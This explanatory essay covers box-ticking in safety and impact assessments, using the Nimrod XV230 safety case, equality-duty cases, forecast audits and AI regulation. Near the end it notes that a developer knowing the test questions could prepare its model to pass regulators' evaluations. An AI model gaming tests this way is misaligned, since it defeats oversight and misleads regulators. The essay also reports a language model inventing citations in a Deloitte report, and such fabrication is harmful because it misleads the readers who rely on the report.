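Box-ticking means producing the required document without the inquiry or open-minded judgement it should record. Reviewers suspect it when an assessor wrote the assessment after making the decision, left out contrary evidence, copied text from another project or gave ratings without reasons. Because careful assessors sometimes do these things too and careless ones can hide them, reviewers learn most by comparing the document with outside evidence, such as dated contracts, maintenance records and the equipment itself.

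### The duty to think

English judges worked out the legal idea in a case about equality. In *Brown* (2008), a disabled woman challenged the government's programme of post office closures. The law required public authorities to have "due regard" to certain goals, such as equal opportunities for disabled people, and the High Court had to decide what that involved. According to the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Legal Case 2*, the judges tentatively put forward six principles:

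1. The people who take the decision must know about the duty.
2. They must consider it before and while they decide.
3. They must do so "in substance, with rigour and with an open mind", which is more than "ticking boxes".
4. They can't pass the duty to someone else. If another body does the practical work, it must be able and willing to fulfil the duty, and the authority must supervise it.
5. The duty is a continuing one.
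6. They should keep records showing that they considered the relevant questions.

Courts cannot directly observe whether officials had an open mind, so they infer it from what the officials did. In *Brown*, the government won without having written a formal equality impact assessment. Officials had considered writing one and reasonably decided it would not help, partly because a separate consultation had already given them relevant information.

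An authority can also fail even if it writes the document. New Law Journal reports that in a 2011 case about Gloucestershire and Somerset councils, the High Court held that producing an impact assessment doesn't prove that a council had due regard to equality. Unlike in equality law, a missing document is itself a breach under data protection law and NEPA. But once the document exists, a reviewer can still ask whether anyone thought the issues through, and the High Court in *Bridges* drew on the equality cases to judge the police's data protection assessment.

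The thinking also has to come before the decision. In a 2023 case about a head teacher who excluded a pupil, summarised by the law reports publisher ICLR, the High Court held that the head had to consider equality before making the decision, because any later consideration would be a justification rather than a reason. But the head did not have to mention the equality duty in the written reasons, and a court could consider evidence of any kind, "whenever created".

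An authority must also obtain any relevant material it lacks, as the court held against the police in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*. This will often mean consulting the groups concerned.

### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew reported warnings of fire and smoke, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They had no way of reaching the fire. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board.

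Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, investigated the wider causes at the government's request. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run back along the aircraft until it met a duct carrying very hot air. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

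Regulations had required a safety case for military aircraft since 2002. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of Nimrods did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost about £400,000.

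Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment for much of that time, so those years provided no evidence about fuel overflowing from that equipment. The RAF had also begun using its ageing Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s.

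Some of the statements in the safety case were simply false. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, written by the body that now regulates British military aircraft, gives several examples:

- The authors relied on a system for detecting and suppressing fire in the part of the aircraft where the fire later started. There was no such system there.
- They wrote that the hot-air duct operated only while the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
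- They treated insulation as keeping the duct's surface cooler, although the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
- They put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. Couplings had leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 about once a fortnight.

BAE also left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of these was Hazard H73, the danger of a catastrophic fire from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

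The Ministry's team had not read BAE's reports carefully. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the key meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Each organisation could take comfort from the others' involvement, so having an independent adviser probably made matters worse. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a specialist who advised Britain's safety regulator on the lessons of the review, repeats Haddon-Cave's judgement that the Ministry had "outsourced its thinking". The Ministry had broken something very like the rule in *Brown* that an authority must supervise a body that does its work.

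The criticism of the safety case doesn't depend on what caused the fire on XV230, because the safety case referred to a fire suppression system that didn't exist. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The enemy presence did cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

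Haddon-Cave later became a judge and co-wrote the High Court's 2019 judgment in *Bridges*. The Nimrod safety case would have failed that judgment's test because it was neither conscientious nor factually sound.

### Signs in the document and its history

The first sign can be that officials committed to a plan before they finished assessing it. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court considered a plan by the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, to resume hunting grey whales. Federal officials signed an agreement in March 1996 to help the tribe get a quota from the International Whaling Commission. They finished their environmental assessment in October 1997 and found that the hunt would have no significant effect. The court held that the officials had committed themselves too early, and ordered a new assessment. They produced one in 2001 and reached the same conclusion.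 They may have been right the first time, or the court may have made them repeat the assessment without making them reconsider.

The Westway case of 1983 involved an assessment that lacked evidence. New York State wanted to build a highway beside Manhattan, partly on landfill in the Hudson River. The environmental impact statement described the water between the old piers as "biologically impoverished". Federal wildlife agencies disagreed, and later sampling found large numbers of young striped bass there. An appeals court upheld a ruling against the landfill permit, reasoning that a court may doubt the factual basis of an assessment if the agency has apparently ignored the conflicting views of other expert agencies. A judge without expertise in fish biology can therefore spot a problem by checking whether the agency responded to the experts' objections.

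Copied text is easier to find. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, members of Congress compared the oil spill response plans of several large companies working in the Gulf of Mexico. The plans were nearly identical. Some covered the protection of walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, and some gave a telephone number for an expert who had died in 2005. Listing the wrong animal shows that neither the company nor the regulator that approved the plan had checked whether that page applied to the Gulf. Even if the error does little harm by itself, it gives a reviewer reason to doubt the estimates on other pages.

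A rating without a reason is a weaker sign, because the author may have had a good reason and not written it down. The sign is stronger when the rating conflicts with records the author could easily have checked, as with the Nimrod's leaking fuel couplings. It is also stronger when nobody noticed an alarming rating, such as the "high" risk to teenagers that Snap says it recorded by mistake in four versions of its chatbot assessment.

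The error about when the hot-air duct operated suggests that nobody had asked the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in drawing up the safety case and that very few knew it existed. At the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". He probably overstated the problem, since consultants can interview drivers and mechanics, but a consultant who has never visited the site will mostly describe the system as it was designed.

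Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He thought some of their length was there to justify invoices and to give the report a "thud factor". Suppose a 300-page safety case spends three pages on each of 100 hazards, whether an engine fire or a slippery step. The author has probably filled in the same form 100 times, and a busy manager may never reach the pages on the fire.

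The last sign is that nobody updates the assessment when the facts change. In November 2004, while people were still working on the Nimrod safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but nobody considered what it meant for the rest of the fleet or the safety case. Even after the safety case was complete, staff could fully consult it from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Boeing made a similar mistake when it extended the 737 MAX's MCAS software to low speeds without consistently updating its safety documents.

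### Common faults and seven traps

The guide that ONR gave nuclear inspectors until June 2026 lists many faults that the regulator had met in practice. Many resemble those in the Nimrod safety case. Operators "tagged on" the argument that risks were as low as reasonably practicable after they had chosen an option, made reports too long by cutting and pasting, and described the plant as designed, without allowing for ageing or later changes.

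ONR's list also includes treating an earlier assumption as a fact, which is harder to spot because it develops between chapters. For example, an author assumes early on that two safety systems are far enough apart that one fire can't reach both, and later treats this as a fact. Suppose a fire has a 1 in 100 chance of disabling each system. If the two chances are independent, a fire will disable both 1 time in 10,000. If the systems are so close that any fire that disables one also disables the other, a fire will disable both 1 time in 100. A reader who begins with the later chapter sees only the smaller number, which understates the risk a hundredfold if the systems are that close.

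ONR also warned of a "good news culture", in which authors play down difficulties or postpone them to an action plan without firm dates. One sign of this is expert judgement that always favours the plant. ONR found that authors usually relied on an expert who supported the claim when evidence was thin, although an honest expert must sometimes conclude that the plant needs improving. If an expert would reach that conclusion one time in ten, the chance that 40 judgements would all be favourable is only about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). Uniformly favourable judgements aren't conclusive evidence of the problem, because a good operator may have fixed what its experts found and reported only the final result. In that case, earlier drafts should contain the unfavourable judgements.

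Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, described seven traps in his 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which Haddon-Cave recommended as compulsory reading. The table follows the Military Aviation Authority's summary and adds a check for each trap.

| Trap | What goes wrong | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| The apologetic safety case | The author starts after the design is final and finds excuses for its defects | Whether the assessment led to any change in the design |
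| The document-centric view | The author aims to produce a document rather than a convincing argument | Whether the author can explain the argument without the document |
| The approximation to the truth | A neat claim, such as that all hazards are under control, hides loose ends | What the underlying list of hazards contains |
| The prescriptive safety case | The author follows a standard clause by clause, or reuses an old structure | Whether the main dangers of this particular system appear |
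| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the safety case after approval | When the people who run the system last used it |
| Imbalance of skills | The assessor has people who can write a safety case, but nobody has the skill to challenge it | Who raised objections, and what happened to them |
| The illusion of pictures | Complex coloured diagrams make the reader overconfident | Whether the argument still works in a few plain sentences |

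Kelly considered the document-centric view the biggest trap, and it helps to explain the others. Someone whose task is to deliver a report succeeds once the client accepts it, and looking for another hazard can only delay acceptance.

### How reviewers find the signs

Several of these checks require material that the assessor didn't plan to publish. A reviewer can begin by demanding every version of the assessment, as the UK Information Commissioner did with Snap. Comparing the drafts shows whether the author changed the analysis or only the wording when new facts arrived. It can also show that the author dropped a risk without explanation.

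Reviewers can then compare the dates of those drafts with the dates of real commitments. The date on the cover isn't enough, because a company may sign a contract, hire staff or announce a launch long before the formal decision. In *Metcalf* the judges looked at when officials had signed the agreement with the tribe. A reviewer of a new product could ask for the advertising schedule. If the company had booked its advertisements before the assessment began, finding a serious problem would have cost the company money.

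Checking the underlying evidence can take little time. Kelly's example of an over-neat claim is "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", with a reference to the hazard log, the assessor's running list of hazards. A reviewer who relies on the claim without opening the log learns nothing. On the Nimrod, 40% of the hazards were open, so a reviewer who picked ten at random would have had more than a 99% chance of finding at least one open hazard (1 − 0.6¹⁰). Random checks are much less likely to find a particular hazard. If the log had contained 100 hazards, ten picks would have had only a 10% chance of including H73, so the reviewer should also read the entry for every hazard that could destroy the aircraft.

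Reviewers can use interviews to test whether the document matches daily work. An RAF engineer could have quickly explained that the hot-air duct was in use throughout the flight. Reviewers can also ask the decision-makers what the assessment changed. If they can't name anything, either the original plan was very good or the assessment had no influence on it.

Finally, a reviewer can check an assessment's claims by inspection. Anyone who had inspected the relevant part of a Nimrod for a fire suppression system would have found that there wasn't one. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Hugh Pennington compared the case to that of a butcher whose food safety plan contained untrue and even impossible claims, which inspectors had missed. Pennington is a microbiologist who led the public inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales. His comparison suggests that the problem isn't limited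 to complicated machines, since a butcher's shop is easy to inspect.

Audits often check the paperwork without testing the assessment itself. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that audits had "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An audit of that kind might well have passed the Nimrod safety case, because the document existed, it listed hazards, and an independent adviser had signed it off.

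Paper audits are cheap, different auditors usually reach the same result, and they catch organisations that have done nothing at all. A regulator with thousands of assessments to review can't send an engineer to every site, but it can use paper audits to choose which sites to visit, as long as it doesn't treat them as proof that the others are safe.

### False alarms

Some of these signs also appear when assessors are honest. The operator of two identical reactors would waste time by rewriting the first reactor's description for the second, and a small charity may not have anyone who writes well. In *Brown*, the government had complied with its duty even though it had no impact assessment at all, which looks worse than having a bad one.

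Reviewers should treat a sign of box-ticking as a reason to ask questions, not as proof. Suppose a regulator receives 100 assessments, of which 20 are box-ticking and 80 are honest. Copied passages appear in 16 of the 20, but also in 20 of the 80. If the regulator rejects every assessment with copied text, it rejects 36, 20 of them honest. It would do much better to ask those 36 assessors how they checked that the copied passages applied to their own project. An operator with twin reactors could easily explain why the same text applies to both, while an oil company couldn't explain why its plan covers walruses if none live where it drills.

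Punishing every sign would also change how people write. Assessors who know that regulators treat short explanations as a sign of box-ticking will write long ones, whether or not they have thought more. In *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), the UK government told public authorities that the duty is "not a rubber stamp", but also warned them against overly bureaucratic approaches. It suggested that a tax reform would probably need an assessment in some depth, while a decision to buy office equipment might need only a brief one. Reviewers should therefore expect some assessments to be short, and judge the length against what could go wrong.

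Haddon-Cave drew a similar lesson and recommended that military safety cases be succinct and easy to understand, that the services write them in-house with a major role for front-line staff, and that everyone call them "risk cases". The new name was meant to change the author's task from showing that an aircraft is safe to listing its risks. This makes the author more likely to ask what could set the aircraft on fire, instead of looking for evidence that it is safe.

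Authors can follow both his advice and the lesson that the lawyer Ruth Boardman took from the Snap decision, that "longer is better", by giving full reasons for the dangers that matter and dealing with the rest briefly. Snap's early assessments were too brief about the risks to teenagers, while the military safety cases Haddon-Cave criticised gave too much space to almost everything other than the dangers that mattered.

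### Polished documents

A skilled author can avoid most of the visible signs. Many safety engineers present their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a main claim branches into smaller claims, with the supporting evidence at the bottom. The diagram makes a claim with no evidence easy to spot, but it can hide weak evidence, because a box labelled "test results" looks the same whether the tests were good or bad. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

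Elaborate probability calculations can also be a sign of box-ticking. ONR found that operators sometimes used them to justify doing nothing, although the data were insufficient or unreliable. The assessment summaries didn't mention the problems with the data, so the managers who read them had a misleading picture of the risk.

Language models make it easier to produce polished, detailed assessments, so detail is weaker evidence of thought than it used to be. Even if a model generates good reasons for a low rating, under *Brown* a public authority must have considered them before deciding.

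The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to examine an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. In 2025 an academic noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. The government said the recommendations had not changed. That is possible, since a false reference doesn't make a conclusion wrong, but it does show that nobody looked up the source.

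One case can't show how common such errors are, and this one became public only because the mistakes were easy to find. Invented references, like the walruses, suggest that nobody checked the text, but better models should produce fewer of them. Reviewers will then learn less from the text of an assessment and more from the records around it. A model can write a plausible account of how engineers debated a hazard, but dated emails, a changed design and the engineers' own memories of the debate are much harder to fake.

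Reviewers can use the same tools. A regulator with a hundred assessments could have a model look for shared passages, or for risks that were dropped between drafts, and then send inspectors to ask about them. For the most serious hazards, inspectors could also set the document aside and ask the person who signed it which danger worried them most and what they changed because of it.

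## Do assessments that pass review turn out to be right?

Most of the forecasts that researchers could check were roughly right. But many forecasts can't be checked, and some important kinds, such as whether a mine will pollute a river, have often been wrong. Researchers have less evidence on whether review makes assessments more accurate, or whether safety cases prevent accidents.

### Forecasts that nobody can test

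An audit of forecasts compares an assessor's predictions with what happened after the project went ahead. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covered 865 predictions about 28 British projects. The researchers used site visits, interviews and documents to check the predictions. They could test 488, and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate.

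The other 377 couldn't be tested, mostly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the timing was wrong. The true success rate was therefore between 44%, if all of those were wrong, and 88%, if all were right.

A 1987 American audit examined 239 forecasts in 29 environmental impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, but only 30% could be called close to the outcome without qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague.

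Assessors have a reason to make vague predictions, which are harder to prove wrong. An assessment that says a road "may disturb some wildlife" will be right whether one badger moves or every badger dies. A forecast that badgers will abandon no more than two of their twelve setts within five years could turn out wrong. A reviewer who only checks that the assessment discusses wildlife may accept the vague version.

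Severity ratings are often untestable too. *Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns* compared two health impact assessments, from Scotland and Wales, with later data. It checked whether each effect went in the predicted direction, but not whether it was as severe as predicted, because the assessments mostly described severity in words.

Audits in Australia have reached different conclusions. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, R.C. Buckley reviewed 181 Australian impact statements in 1991 and found their predictions less than 50% accurate. Bailey and Hobbs, in *Environmental auditing*, found the accuracy of predictions about artificial waterways in Western Australia encouraging, but they lacked the monitoring data to check many of them. Auditors choose different projects and define accuracy differently, so these results don't show that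 one country's assessors are better than another's.

Assessors seem better at listing effects than at estimating their size. The British audit found only six effects that nobody had predicted. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), likewise says that assessors rarely miss an effect but often misjudge its size. It also says that their reports tend to leave out how uncertain the predictions are.

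### Bats and mine water

Overall success rates can mislead because they count easy and hard forecasts equally. A developer who correctly predicts 19 minor effects but misses the poisoning of a river has a success rate of 95%. Audits that focus on a single serious harm avoid this problem, and they have found lower success rates.

Lintott, Richardson and colleagues, in *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*, searched for dead bats at British wind farms and obtained the original assessments for 29 of them. In 18 of these, the assessor had either decided no bat survey was necessary or predicted no significant effect on protected species. The researchers found dead bats at half of those 18 sites, with estimates from 1 to 64 deaths a month between July and October. Sixty-four deaths a month is hard to reconcile with a prediction of no significant effect, though one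 death a month doesn't refute it.

The risk level in an assessment did not significantly predict how many bats died. The sites' rankings by predicted risk and by deaths were only weakly correlated (0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match). The researchers suggest that turbines may attract bats, for instance by attracting insects, so a survey done before the turbines are built can't show how many bats will come later. Surveyors also mostly work at ground level, well below the blades.

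This evidence covers only wind farms that were built. If good assessments led planners to refuse permission at the most dangerous sites, those successes would be missing from the sample. Safeguards can also make a correct warning look too pessimistic, as when an assessor predicts many deaths and the operator prevents them by stopping the turbines on certain nights. This effect doesn't explain the whole result, however, since one of the sites with safeguards had the highest death rate.

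Assessments of mines have a worse record. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, found that harm to water was common at American mines. Failed safeguards were the most frequent cause, and errors in studying the rock and the flow of water were another. These results give reason to question the US Supreme Court's decision in *Methow Valley*, which let an agency approve a project after discussing safeguards it had not fully worked out.

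The newest follow-up is Northeastern Minnesotans for Wilderness' *Modern Mine Study* (2025), which covers eight American mines that received permits after 1990. For six of them, the researchers could compare numerical predictions with monitoring data, and at all six the water was significantly worse than predicted. If assessors were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, they would be too optimistic at all six mines only 1 time in 64. The study left out mines in deserts, so its sample doesn't represent all mines. The group also campaigns to protect wilderness, and environmental campaigners supported the 2006 study, but both studies rely on recorded predictions and measurements, which a mining company could check.

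An audit's findings also depend on when it takes place. At the Beartrack gold mine in Idaho, sulphate in a nearby stream peaked in 2005, five years after production ended. An auditor who visited during the last year of production would have missed the worst of the pollution.

Compliance records can't replace an audit either. At the East Boulder mine in Montana, groundwater exceeded the drinking water standard for nitrate. A 2010 permit change set a boundary around the affected wells, within which exceeding the standard no longer counted as a violation.

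The mine that operates may also differ from the one in the assessment. *Undermining environmental assessment laws* (2022) reports that companies made 49 requests for changes at 15 of 23 approved mines in British Columbia, and that officials approved 98% of them. Forecasts of benefits need checking too. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023), an audit of economic forecasts for coal mines in the same province, points out that officials often approve projects because they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm, but rarely find out whether the benefits arrived.

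### Checking every road

England's national roads agency checks its forecasts for each major scheme one year and five years after opening. Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) of Major Schemes* (2015) combined the results for 81 schemes. About 70% of the environmental effects were as expected, 16% were better and 13% were worse. Unlike the forecasts for mines, these show no general bias towards optimism, although the agency assessed its own forecasts.

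The safety forecasts were poor. Fewer than half of the schemes reduced collisions by an amount within 50% of the prediction. For a forecast of 20 fewer collisions, any reduction from 10 to 30 would have been within that range. If the agency had not gone back to count collisions, it could have continued to use those forecasts to justify new roads.

It is less clear whether checking has made the forecasts better. In 2015 the agency reported that its cost estimates had become steadily more accurate since 2004, and found some evidence that its traffic forecasts had improved. But *POPE Meta Insight Paper 2019* (2019) found that forecasts of traffic after opening were accurate for only 59% of schemes, often because traffic had grown less than expected. The share of schemes on course to meet their landscape objectives fell from 93% in the 2010 review to 80% in 2015.

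Even this programme can't check everything. The *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet* from National Highways, the agency's successor, lists obstacles such as missing forecast reports and data that staff collected differently before and after opening. An assessor could prevent much of this by deciding in advance what to measure and keeping the forecast in a form others can use.

### Does review make assessments more accurate?

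To find out, researchers could compare assessments written before and after a reform or a lost lawsuit. They could grade the documents with a checklist, as *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance* did for Indian projects. That study found the reports strong at identifying sources of pollution, which was unsurprising because the researchers had selected reports that covered pollution.

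A checklist can show whether review leads to fuller documents, but not whether it leads to more accurate forecasts. Snap's fifth assessment of its chatbot would outscore the fourth on almost any checklist, but the Information Commissioner never tested the fifth's predictions about users. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to wait for the outcomes under both sets of rules, and there are too few audits for a reliable comparison.

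According to the Congressional Research Service, plaintiffs suing under NEPA commonly claim that an agency wrote no assessment, misjudged how significant an effect would be, or failed to consider relevant information or comments. Since *Seven County*, agencies have won over 80% of the decisions in WilmerHale's count, but that win rate does not measure how many assessments are good.

Suppose an agency writes 1,000 assessments, 200 of them bad. Objectors sue over ten of the bad ones, and a deferential court upholds eight, so the agency wins 80% of its cases even though all ten assessments were bad. If a stricter court had upheld only two of the same ten, the success rate would have been 20%. Neither figure gives any information about the 990 assessments that nobody challenged.

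Better assessments might not raise the success rate either. If the agency cut the number of bad assessments from 200 to 100, objectors could still find ten to sue over. The agency might also withdraw or repair its weakest assessments before a judge reviewed them. Refusal rates have a related limitation, even where a regulator examines every application. The Building Safety Regulator's figures measure how often it was satisfied, which doesn't establish how often the buildings were safe.

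### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

People disagree about whether writing a safety case makes a system safer. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a plant is safe will look for reasons to think so, and may not look hard for a fault that would show it isn't. The Nimrod's safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

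Leveson and Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, also thought there was little evidence that safety cases worked as a tool for regulators. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports two further objections. Leveson pointed out that every safety case contains different arguments and evidence, so an understaffed regulator would struggle to learn to judge them well. Steinzor opposed bringing the British system to the American petrochemical industry because the US regulator lacked the resources to run it.

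Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases was more effective than regulation without them. They looked at six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Experts in each industry reviewed the literature in early 2011, two others checked each review, and the team discussed the results at a workshop. This was a quick survey that could have missed studies, but its main finding is notable because Tim Kelly, the safety engineer who described the seven traps, was a co-author. Industries had adopted safety cases because making reasoning about safety explicit seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit.

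Some comparisons cast doubt on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Civil aviation has very few accidents, yet regulators don't require safety cases to certify aircraft. A review of Britain's rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Railway accidents continued to decline after safety cases were introduced in 1994, but the decline had begun earlier, and the government was privatising the industry at the same time.

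Defenders reply that evidence is lacking because the effect is hard to measure. Studying a plant's hazards seems unlikely to make it more dangerous, and a bad safety case such as the Nimrod's may only show that people did the work badly. Sujan and colleagues also cite a study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand, where safety cases were still accepted as the most effective approach despite problems in practice. Aviation shows that an industry can be very safe without safety cases, but it has detailed rules and long experience with similar machines, which a new industry would lack.

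The defenders' argument is reasonable for the analysis but less convincing for the document. Reports on chemical plants often run to several hundred pages, and engineers who write them have less time for the plant. If a company hires a consultant to produce a standard report, its own staff may learn nothing about the hazards. Sujan and colleagues concluded that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. Haddon-Cave had proposed something similar when he renamed safety cases "risk cases".

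### Studies that could settle it

Counting major accidents would take too long to show whether safety cases reduce risk. Suppose a country has 200 chemical plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident per year. On average, there would be two accidents in ten years, or one if safety cases halved the risk. But even if safety cases did nothing, there would be about a 41% chance of at most one accident in the decade.

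A regulator could instead count smaller failures that often precede accidents, such as gas leaks. When introducing safety cases, it could require randomly chosen plants to write theirs first, then compare the number of leaks there with the number at plants still waiting. Inspectors would need to count the leaks themselves, since a company that has just promised to prevent leaks might underreport them.

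To test for confirmation bias more directly, researchers could give 60 teams of engineers the same design, with ten serious faults hidden in it. A third would argue that the design was safe, a third would argue that it was dangerous, and the rest would list its hazards. If the teams arguing for safety found four faults on average and the others found seven, Leveson's objection would be hard to dismiss. The researchers could then give the teams' documents to outside reviewers and count how many of the missed faults the reviewers catch.

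The experiment wouldn't show whether managers fix the faults that engineers find, so it would complement the trial at real plants.

### Asking for a track record

A reviewer can ask how an assessor's earlier forecasts turned out without waiting for these studies. Two mining companies might submit equally thorough assessments, each predicting that a river will stay clean. If the first can show that 18 of its last 20 forecasts about water were right, and the second only 9 of its last 20, the reviewer has good reason to trust the first company more. The reviewer could not have learned this from the new assessments.

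The record is useful only if the company couldn't choose which forecasts to include. A reviewer should ask for all of them, with the original wording and the measurements, and count the vague ones separately rather than as successes. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because if a company's mines always pollute more than it predicted, a regulator can demand a larger margin of safety next time.

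Such a record is often hard to get. Kuipers and colleagues found that there was no single archive of American environmental assessments, and that water data from working mines ranged from disorganised paper files to convenient electronic records. They recommended making the measurements public. In Canada, companies run follow-up programmes after some projects go ahead, and the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Guidance for Proponents* lists improving forecasts in future assessments as one reason to check old ones.

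A new company has no record of past predictions, and even a good record is weak evidence that a company can predict rare disasters. A company that has accurately predicted noise and traffic for 20 years may still misjudge the chance that a dam will collapse. But the reviewer can check forecasts about the safeguards, such as how often a valve will stick or how quickly staff will respond to an alarm. If the valve sticks ten times as often as predicted, the company's estimate of the chance of a disaster is probably too low as well.

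## What do AI laws and company commitments give a reviewer to check?

AI laws mostly give a reviewer a company's own safety policy and a summary of how it assessed each model's risks. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish both, but those laws don't let officials reject a model because its risks are too high. The European Commission, by contrast, can question a company's assessment, run its own tests and, in extreme cases, take the model off the market. Several American companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but the standards those auditors will apply are still unsettled.

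### Keeping a promise and justifying a risk

Suppose a developer's policy forbids it to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless its filters block 99% of dangerous requests. Tests show that the filters block 97%, and the developer releases the model anyway. A reviewer doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model is to find that the developer broke its policy. If the policy had required only 95%, the same release would have complied.

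To judge whether the risk is acceptable, a reviewer has to go further and ask the developer to explain why 97% is enough. A figure of 99% would need the same explanation. A nuclear operator has this second duty when it submits a safety case, whereas American AI laws mostly impose the first.

| Law | What the company must write | When | Who sees it | Who may reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | An assessment of serious risks and the measures against them; under the Code of Practice, a framework and a report on each model | By the time the model goes on the market, with later updates | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases | The European Commission, which can demand changes, impose fines or restrict the model |
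| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | Framework reviewed yearly; model report by release; internal-use summaries about every three months | The public, except that internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | Nobody in advance; the Attorney General can sue over a document that breaks the law |
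| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a framework "in detail" | Much the same | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, though the new office can also make rules |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus an independent auditor's report | Audit every year | The public sees a redacted audit report; the state's emergency agency and Attorney General can ask for access | As in California; the auditor can report failures but can't block a model |

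### The EU AI Act

The EU places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", usually because the models are very capable. The European Commission says these companies must notify it of the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

A company can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets these duties. Under the Code's safety chapter, it writes a framework that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. It promises to go ahead with a model only if the model's risks meet those criteria, and it sends a report explaining why they do to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Of the four regimes, this comes closest to requiring a safety case, although the company chooses the criteria. A company that doesn't follow the Code must demonstrate "alternative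 adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes a further regulation, in force since 10 August, which governs how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine.

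That regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission request a model's source code, its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and any access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers do. This is useful because a company that knew the test questions could prepare its model to pass them.

The Commission has begun by requesting information from AI providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* says that more than 30 companies received requests. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission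 could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

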